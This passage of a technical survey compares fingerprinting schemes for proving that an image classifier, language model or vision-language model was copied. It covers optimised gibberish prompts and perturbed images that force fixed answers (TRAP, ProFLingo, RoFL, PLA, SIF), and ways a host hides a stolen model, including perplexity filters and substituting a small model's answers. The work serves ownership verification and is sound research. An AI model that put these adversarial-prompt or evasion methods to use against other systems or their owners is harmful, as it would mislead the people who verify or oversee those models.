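AKH looked much weaker in the tests by Yang and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 it had an AUC of 0.723, compared with 0.957 for AnaFP, and it also scored below ADV-TRA and the universal perturbation. Geng and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.710 for AKH and 0.893 for their own scheme, IrisFP, on the same dataset and architecture.

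These results contradict the earlier ones less than they seem, because Godinot and colleagues never tested the universal perturbation or ADV-TRA, and AnaFP and IrisFP did not yet exist. IPGuard is the only perturbation-based scheme in all three studies, and AKH had a higher AUC than IPGuard in 14 of the 15 comparisons from 2026, though sometimes by very little. AKH and ADV-TRA were each the best of the four older schemes in 5 of Geng and colleagues' 11 settings. For networks that classify proteins represented as graphs, AKH scored 0.854, IPGuard 0.636 and AnaFP 0.926.

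AnaFP and IrisFP also use reference models to choose their inputs, and AKH doesn't. Without selection or grouping, IrisFP's perturbed inputs scored 0.691 on CIFAR-10, slightly below AKH's 0.710 in the same experiments. That difference is well within the variation between runs, but it gives no evidence that perturbation alone works better than ordinary mistakes. In a fairer test, AKH would use the same reference models to discard the mistakes that independent models share.

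The choice of competing methods can't explain the whole difference, because AKH itself did worse in Yang and colleagues' tests than in Godinot and colleagues'. In Godinot and colleagues' tests, AKH detected 78% of copies trained on probabilities and wrongly flagged 5% of independent models. At the threshold Yang and colleagues report, it detected 63% of distilled copies and wrongly flagged 40% of independent models.

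The test models are a likely cause. If Yang and colleagues distilled their source model on its own training images, it probably made few mistakes there for the copies to learn. Every scheme had trouble identifying their distilled copies, and AnaFP's lead over AKH on them was small outside CIFAR-10 (0.596 against 0.592 on CIFAR-100, and 0.792 against 0.765 on handwritten digits). The independent models also differ. Godinot and colleagues describe theirs as unrelated, so they may have learned from different data, whereas an independent network trained on the owner's data may well misclassify the same photographs.

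AKH may also have changed. Yang and colleagues describe it as using training images that the source model misclassifies, whereas Godinot and colleagues suggest the test set. After 600 passes through the data, the few training images that a network still misclassifies are probably ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so independent models may make the same mistakes. A thief who fine-tunes on those images with their true labels would also be training the copy to correct the mistakes that make up the fingerprint.

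The number of queries probably matters less. Geng and colleagues allowed every scheme 200 queries, which seems to be more than AKH needs. AnaFP used about 56 inputs on CIFAR-10, and Yang and colleagues give no number for AKH. AKH could run short of misclassified images if it had to rely on training images, but a model with 95% accuracy would still misclassify 500 images in a test set of 10,000.

Some of the apparent decline comes from using AUC as the measure. Suppose half of the copies match better than every independent model, and the other half match no better than independent models do. The AUC is then 0.75, which looks poor beside 0.957, but the owner still catches about 52% of copies at 5% FPR. AKH's results on CIFAR-10 roughly follow this pattern. It recognised nearly all pruned copies but did little better than chance on distilled ones, so its overall AUC depends heavily on how many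 copies of each kind the test includes.

### Perturbing the mistakes

An owner can also combine the two methods by starting a perturbation from an image that the source model already gets wrong. Godinot and colleagues recombined the parts of IPGuard, ModelDiff, SAC and Zest into about 100 new schemes. On ModelReuse, starting IPGuard from misclassified images raised its TPR from roughly 71% to 81%. Many of the other combinations did worse than existing schemes, so this gain may be partly due to picking a good result out of about 100.

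The hybrid might work because a copy and an independent model probably classify the unperturbed image differently. If we perturb the white cat that the source model classifies as a dog until that model classifies it as a frog, a copy probably also starts with "dog" and has a similar boundary nearby. An independent model probably starts with "cat", and the perturbation was not designed to change "cat" to "frog".

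Geng and colleagues describe the AKH in their experiments as this hybrid, but their timings raise some doubt. Their AKH took 11 seconds, compared with 59 for IPGuard, while Yang and colleagues needed 20 seconds just to find misclassified images. If Geng and colleagues did run the hybrid, its AUC of 0.221 on adversarially trained copies of a CIFAR-100 classifier suggests that perturbing misclassified images brings back the weakness that unperturbed ones avoid. An owner who mainly fears extraction followed by adversarial training would then do better to leave the images as they are.

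## Do perturbation-based fingerprints work for language and vision-language models?

Fingerprints made from optimised prompts or images can be used to identify most public models fine-tuned from the source model, and they hardly ever match unrelated models. But whoever runs a copy can defeat most of these fingerprints by inspecting or altering incoming queries.

### What changes when the answer is text

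A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An owner can't change a token by a tiny amount, as they could a pixel, so the perturbation is a string of extra tokens, usually gibberish, placed before or after an ordinary question.

The answer is also open-ended, because a language model builds it one token at a time. The probability of an answer y with n tokens is

p(y | h, x) = p(y₁ | h, x) × p(y₂ | h, x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | h, x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

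where x is the owner's prompt and h is the text that the service adds around it. If each of five tokens has a probability of 0.9, the model gives the whole answer 59% of the time. If fine-tuning lowers each probability to 0.7, it gives the answer only 17% of the time. A long recorded answer is very unlikely to come from an unrelated model by accident, but it is also easier for fine-tuning to disrupt.

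The owner doesn't control h, which usually includes a system prompt (standing instructions that users don't see) and a template that separates the user's words from the model's. Most services choose tokens partly at random, so the same query can get different answers. A service can also screen queries before they reach the model.

### A number that only one model gives

Asking a model what it is doesn't reliably identify it. *TRAP* (Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenChat 3.5 claimed to be GPT-4, and that a system prompt could make GPT-4 Turbo claim to be Claude.

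In their scheme, the owner asks for a random number and adds 20 tokens, which a search program has chosen so that the source model gives one particular number. Other models should give some other number. Gubri and colleagues made 100 such prompts for each of three source models and sent every prompt ten times to each of ten models. The table shows how often the source model gave the recorded number, with the highest rate among the nine other models in brackets:

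| Source model | 3 digits | 4 digits | 5 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 99.0% (2.1%) | 95.0% (1.0%) | 77.2% (0.0%) |
| Guanaco-7B | 100% (0.1%) | 100% (0.0%) | 96.0% (0.0%) |
| Vicuna-7B | 96.0% (4.0%) | 97.0% (0.0%) | 75.5% (0.1%) |

Four digits seem to be the best compromise, since a fifth digit makes the source model itself much less reliable.

Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B both started from the weights of LLaMA, an earlier model from Meta, yet prompts made on one almost never worked on the other. TRAP can therefore tell apart two models with the same ancestor, which suits an owner who wants to know whether a service runs exactly their model. But the result also suggests that fine-tuning could erase the fingerprint. Gubri and colleagues tested changes to the model's settings but not to its weights. At the usual sampling temperatures, below 1, Llama-2-7B-chat still gave the recorded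 number at least 81% of the time, but some system prompts made the fingerprint fail.

Text also creates a risk of false matches that is mostly absent with images, because tokens can carry a meaning that any model understands. One prompt made for Llama-2-7B-chat contained "forty seven" and "XIII", and Guanaco-13B answered 4713. The search now excludes hundreds of number-related words, which cut false matches for Llama-2-7B-chat from 3.8% to 0.13%.

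### Wrong answers that fine-tuned copies repeat

In *ProFLingo*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wanted a fingerprint that fine-tuned copies would keep. They wrote 50 simple questions with a wrong answer for each, such as that the sun rises in the north. For each question, they searched for a 32-token prefix that makes the source model give that answer.

The search uses two templates at once so that the prefix doesn't depend on the exact text around it. To keep meaning out of the prefix, it also allows only word fragments and bans the key word of the wrong answer. On the source model, Llama-2-7B, the finished prompts worked at least 92% of the time with each of the six templates tested.

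These are some of the matching rates on other models, compared with prompts from an existing attack that lacks the restrictions on meaning:

| Model tested | Relation to Llama-2-7B | ProFLingo | Existing attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | Fine-tuned copy | 58% | 68% |
| Meditron-7B | Fine-tuned copy | 46% | 42% |
| Orca-2-7B | Fine-tuned copy | 36% | 20% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Fine-tuned copy | 18% | 22% |
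| Llama-2-13B | Larger model in the same series | 10% | 34% |
| Phi-2 | Unrelated | 2% | 16% |
| Gemma-7B-it | Unrelated | 4% | 4% |

With ProFLingo, the eight fine-tuned copies matched on 18% to 58% of questions, and no unrelated model exceeded 4%. The existing attack also separated copies from unrelated models with an AUC of 1.0, but its lowest-scoring copy matched on only two more of the 50 questions than Phi-2 did. Llama-2-13B, which isn't a copy, matched more often than three of the eight copies.

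The gap was narrower for Mistral-7B-v0.1. Its fine-tuned copies matched on 14% to 32% of questions, and unrelated models again matched on at most 4%. The lowest-scoring copy matched on seven questions and unrelated models on at most two, so a few odd answers could change the gap considerably. Jin and colleagues also gave models that answer partly at random three attempts at each question and counted one success as a match, which gives both copies and unrelated models more chances to match.

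Mistral-7B-v0.2 matched on 70% of questions, far more than any acknowledged copy of v0.1 did. Jin and colleagues treat it as a separately trained model that resembles v0.1 because the same company trained it in a similar way. But v0.2 may have started from v0.1's weights, in which case the fingerprint was right. The experiment can't show which explanation is correct.

When Llama-2-7B was fine-tuned at a high learning rate, the fingerprint's matching rate fell from 96% to 62% after 800 examples. The decline slowed after about 40,000 examples, and the lowest rate over 240,000 examples was 24%. The rate for Llama-2-7B-chat was even lower, at 18%, probably because Meta fine-tuned it much more heavily than most model thieves could afford to.

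### Prompts that fine-tuning seldom touches

*RoFL* (Tsai, Guo and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from the idea that fine-tuning changes a model most on text like its training data. A prompt made of very improbable tokens is unlike any such data, so the model's response to it should change less. A later version of the paper calls the scheme RAFP.

The owner takes an improbable string of tokens, records the source model's most likely response, and then adjusts the string to make that response more reliable. The recorded answer is therefore one that the model already tends to give, as in the untargeted fingerprints for image classifiers. The full version also uses modified copies M′ and several system prompts h, and looks for the prompt x that maximises

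sum over M′ and h of log p_M′(y | h, x)

so that the same response y is likely on all of them. This resembles the use of reference copies in AnaFP and IrisFP.

Tsai and colleagues made ten fingerprints for each of four source models and fine-tuned each model on five datasets. The average matching rates on the fine-tuned copies were 93% to 100%. (They call this the "true positive rate", although it counts matching prompts and not copies detected.)

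RoFL did less well on nine public descendants of Llama-2-7B, with matching rates from 20% to 100% and an average of 60%. ProFLingo averaged 44% on the same models but did better than RoFL on one, Meditron, at 60% against 20%. Every RoFL figure is a multiple of 20%, so these tests may have used only five prompts per model, in which case RoFL matched Meditron on a single answer.

The public models probably differ more from the source because their developers trained them longer, on more specialised data, and gave them their own system prompts. The reference copies also mattered much more for these models. Without them, RoFL matched none of its prompts on five of the nine public descendants, and the average was only 18%. On models the researchers fine-tuned themselves, RoFL matched at 80% or more even without the reference copies, so a test only on lightly fine-tuned models would have made those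 copies seem almost unnecessary.

None of the five unrelated models matched any RoFL prompt, while two of them matched ProFLingo on one question in ten. With only five models tested, however, RoFL's false-accusation rate could still be as high as 45%, by the formula used earlier for innocent models.

All these language models date from 2024 or earlier and have at most 13 billion parameters. Newer models often reason at length before answering, which could make a recorded answer harder to elicit. For two models trained to explain their reasoning, Jin and colleagues already had to add an instruction to answer directly.

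### Quantized and merged copies

Tsai and colleagues report that RoFL also survives quantization. In tests on two vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, ProFLingo matched on 76% and 95% of queries after 8-bit quantization. Quantizing to 4 bits weakened the fingerprint more, as it did with image classifiers, and the matches fell to 43% and 78%.

Developers also merge language models, combining the weights of several into one. Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues (2025) point out in *MergePrint* that no one had studied whether fingerprints survive merging. Their own method is a watermark, because it embeds the identifying behaviour in the model. The main experiments with TRAP, ProFLingo and RoFL don't include merged copies, so it is unclear whether a merged model would keep enough of the source model's behaviour for these fingerprints to match.

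### Filters and altered queries

A service can spot a gibberish prompt by its perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × sum over tokens of log p(token | earlier tokens) )

A perplexity of 100 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. Zhao, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *SIF*, measured an average of 76 for ordinary queries and 1,261 for ProFLingo's. (This is a different group from the one that tested pruning on LeNet5 and CifarNet.)

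Tsai and colleagues tested a filter that blocks any prompt with a higher perplexity than 95% of natural prompts, and it rejected every ordinary RoFL prompt. They then added a perplexity penalty to the search. With a mild penalty, the filter rejected only 20% of the prompts, but the matching rate on fine-tuned copies fell from 100% to 80%. A stronger penalty lowered rejections to 10% and the matching rate to 60%. More natural prompts are harder to block, but they are also less rare, and that rarity protects the fingerprint from fine-tuning.

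Even accidental changes to a query can make it fail. *EverTracer* (2025) randomly deleted 5% or 10% of the characters and found ProFLingo particularly fragile, since even slight deletions could make its prompts fail.

In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested ten fingerprinting schemes against a model host trying to evade them. Their attacks completely defeated eight, including RoFL and ProFLingo, while keeping the model useful to ordinary users.

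Every query an owner sends to a suspect model reveals a fingerprint prompt to the host, who can then block it or train the model to answer it differently. Tsai and colleagues therefore suggest that the owner publish cryptographic hashes of some prompts before releasing the model, investigate suspects with freshly made prompts, and reveal one of the hashed prompts only to prove the claim.

### Trigger images that overcome a resisting model

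With a vision-language model, the owner can again perturb continuous pixels, although the answer is still text. The owner can alter a photograph slightly so that the model gives a fixed, unexpected answer to an ordinary question about it. For example, the image might show a skier, and the recorded answer to "Describe the image in detail" might be "CVPR conference".

An ordinary search tends to overfit, producing an image that works only with the source model's exact weights. *Tracking the Copyright of Large Vision-Language Models through Parameter Learning Adversarial Images* (2025) addresses this by letting the model resist. While the search adjusts the image to make the recorded answer more likely, the model's weights change to make it less likely. The method is called PLA, for Parameter Learning Attack. Its aim is roughly to find

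max over δ of [ min over small weight changes Δ of log p_{θ+Δ}(y | x + δ) ]

where θ stands for the source model's weights, x for the question with its original photograph, δ for the change to the pixels, and y for the recorded answer.

Fine-tuning also changes the weights, but it isn't aimed at suppressing this one answer. An image that still works when the weights are changed specifically to resist it should have some margin left when they are changed for another purpose. AnaFP's lower bound relies on the same reasoning, but uses a formula instead of a search. The protection should hold only while fine-tuning changes the model by about as much as the resistance did.

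Zhao and colleagues compared three kinds of trigger image on fine-tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a public vision-language model. The first kind came from an ordinary search, the second from a search with random noise in the weights, and the third from PLA:

| Fine-tuned version | Ordinary search | Random weight noise | PLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 7% | 13% | 49% |
| Mathematics with images | 0% | 18% | 37% |
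| Questions about photographs (V7W) | 5% | 20% | 29% |
| Questions about text in images | 3% | 21% | 25% |
| TikZ, a public model | 2% | 14% | 13% |
| LlavaMix, a public model | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Ordinary trigger images barely survive fine-tuning. Resistance helps much more than random noise on some versions, as one would expect if the search has to account for the worst change rather than an average one. On the two public models, it helps no more than noise. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure on LlavaMix to a large set of instructions and responses in its training data, which pulled the model back towards answers that fit the picture.

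The comparison comes from a paper that proposes a competing scheme. PLA may do better with settings chosen by its own designers, but they would still have to explain its rate of zero on LlavaMix.

### SIF and answers that look normal

The skier example also shows why such a fingerprint is easy to notice, since the query looks harmless but the answer doesn't fit the image. Zhao and colleagues describe a thief who runs a small public model alongside the stolen one. If a query has abnormal perplexity, or the two models give very different answers, the thief sends the small model's answer instead. In their tests, this defense reduced ProFLingo's matching rate to zero and PLA's to 7% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 11% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It added about 14% to the computation and flagged fewer than 5% of normal queries.

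Their own scheme, SIF, hides the fingerprint in the choice of words. It borrows from text watermarking, in which a secret key selects half of the vocabulary and the text generator is made to use those words more often. SIF instead perturbs the image so that the unmodified model uses them more often when it describes the picture. The description still fits the image, so the stolen model's output broadly agrees with the small one's.

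To check a suspect, the owner counts how many tokens in its answer are on the list. If s is their share, and unmarked text has an average share μ with a standard deviation σ, the score is

z = (s − μ)/σ

Suppose unmarked 100-token answers contain an average of 50 tokens from the list, with a standard deviation of 5. An answer with 70 such tokens has a z-score of 4, which would rarely happen by chance, but a reader would notice nothing unusual.

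SIF also prepares for modified copies, but it simulates the worst shift in the model's internal activations, whereas PLA changes the weights. Simulating this shift made less difference than the hidden wording. On LlavaMix, SIF matched on 26% of images without the simulated shift and 31% with it, while PLA matched on none.

The main results, on 200 images, were as follows:

| Test | PLA on LLaVA | SIF on LLaVA | PLA on Qwen | SIF on Qwen |
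|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit quantization | 79% | 89% | 94% | 98% |
| 4-bit quantization | 40% | 49% | 76% | 88% |
| Six fine-tuned versions | 0–49% | 31–67% | 14–79% | 43–89% |
| Thief compares answers | 7% | 86% | 11% | 85% |

SIF did better in every row, with its largest lead in the test that Zhao and colleagues designed to expose the earlier schemes. Its matching rate was still 78% after another program paraphrased the answers.

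Changes to the image did far more damage. Saving it as a JPEG reduced SIF's matching rate to 18%, and resizing it to 224 by 224 pixels reduced it to 23%. PLA's rate fell to zero in both cases. Many services resize or compress uploaded pictures, so a thief could weaken the fingerprint without suspecting it was there.

SIF had no false matches on the unrelated models in the tests, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers chose each image's threshold so that none of those models exceeded it. If a threshold is the highest score among four unrelated models, a fifth model of the same sort would exceed it about one time in five, roughly as often as a real copy does after JPEG compression. The thresholds may be stricter than this, but only tests on new unrelated models can show how often SIF makes a false match.

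### How often prompts and images transfer

The matches with unrelated models are also measurements of targeted transfer, since each requires one particular answer. They are very low:

| Fingerprint | Matching rate on separately trained models |
|---|---|
| TRAP, four digits | 0–1% |
| ProFLingo | 0–4%, and 10% for Llama-2-13B |
| Prompts from an existing attack | 4–16%, and 34% for Llama-2-13B |
| PLA trigger images | 0–0.5% |

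The ranges for prompts exclude Mistral-7B-v0.2 because its origin is unclear. PLA's images produced only one match in 200 on LLaVA-1.5-13B. That model uses the same image encoder as LLaVA-1.5-7B, so a perturbation should shift the encoder's output by the same amount in both. The low match rate suggests that the fingerprint depends mainly on how the language part of the model responds to that shift.

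These rates don't show that unrelated models ignore the perturbations, because a different wrong answer doesn't count as a match.

Weak transfer makes false accusations less likely and lets the owner accept a low matching rate as evidence. Six matches in 50 would not be evidence of copying for a CIFAR-10 classifier, but with ProFLingo they are three times the highest count for any unrelated model. Transfer is stronger to models that share an ancestor with the source, and a match with such a model raises the same dispute over ancestry as it does for image classifiers.

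### Reading the fingerprint from inside the model

An owner who can obtain a suspect model's weights can fingerprint it from its internal activations, without having to provoke an unusual answer. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Xu and Sheng (2026) average a model's activations at each layer over harmful requests and, separately, over harmless ones. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with refusing. They average these directions over the middle layers to get the fingerprint, and use the cosine between two models' fingerprints to measure their similarity.

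In a test, this method assigned all 76 modified copies to the correct one of six families. Quantized copies had a cosine similarity of at least 0.966 with their source model, and merged copies had 0.67 to 0.79. Cosines between independently trained models averaged below 0.01 in absolute value. Copies that had lost their safety training, and with it much of the behaviour behind the fingerprint, still scored about 0.5.

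Pruning weakened it more. A pruned Llama-3.1-8B had cosines of only about 0.3 with other members of its family. A "distilled" version scored 0.53 to 0.63 with the unpruned ones, but DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning Llama's weights on another model's outputs. Because it is a modified copy of Llama, its scores are little evidence of how the method would do on extracted copies. An extracted copy with fresh weights would be a much harder test.
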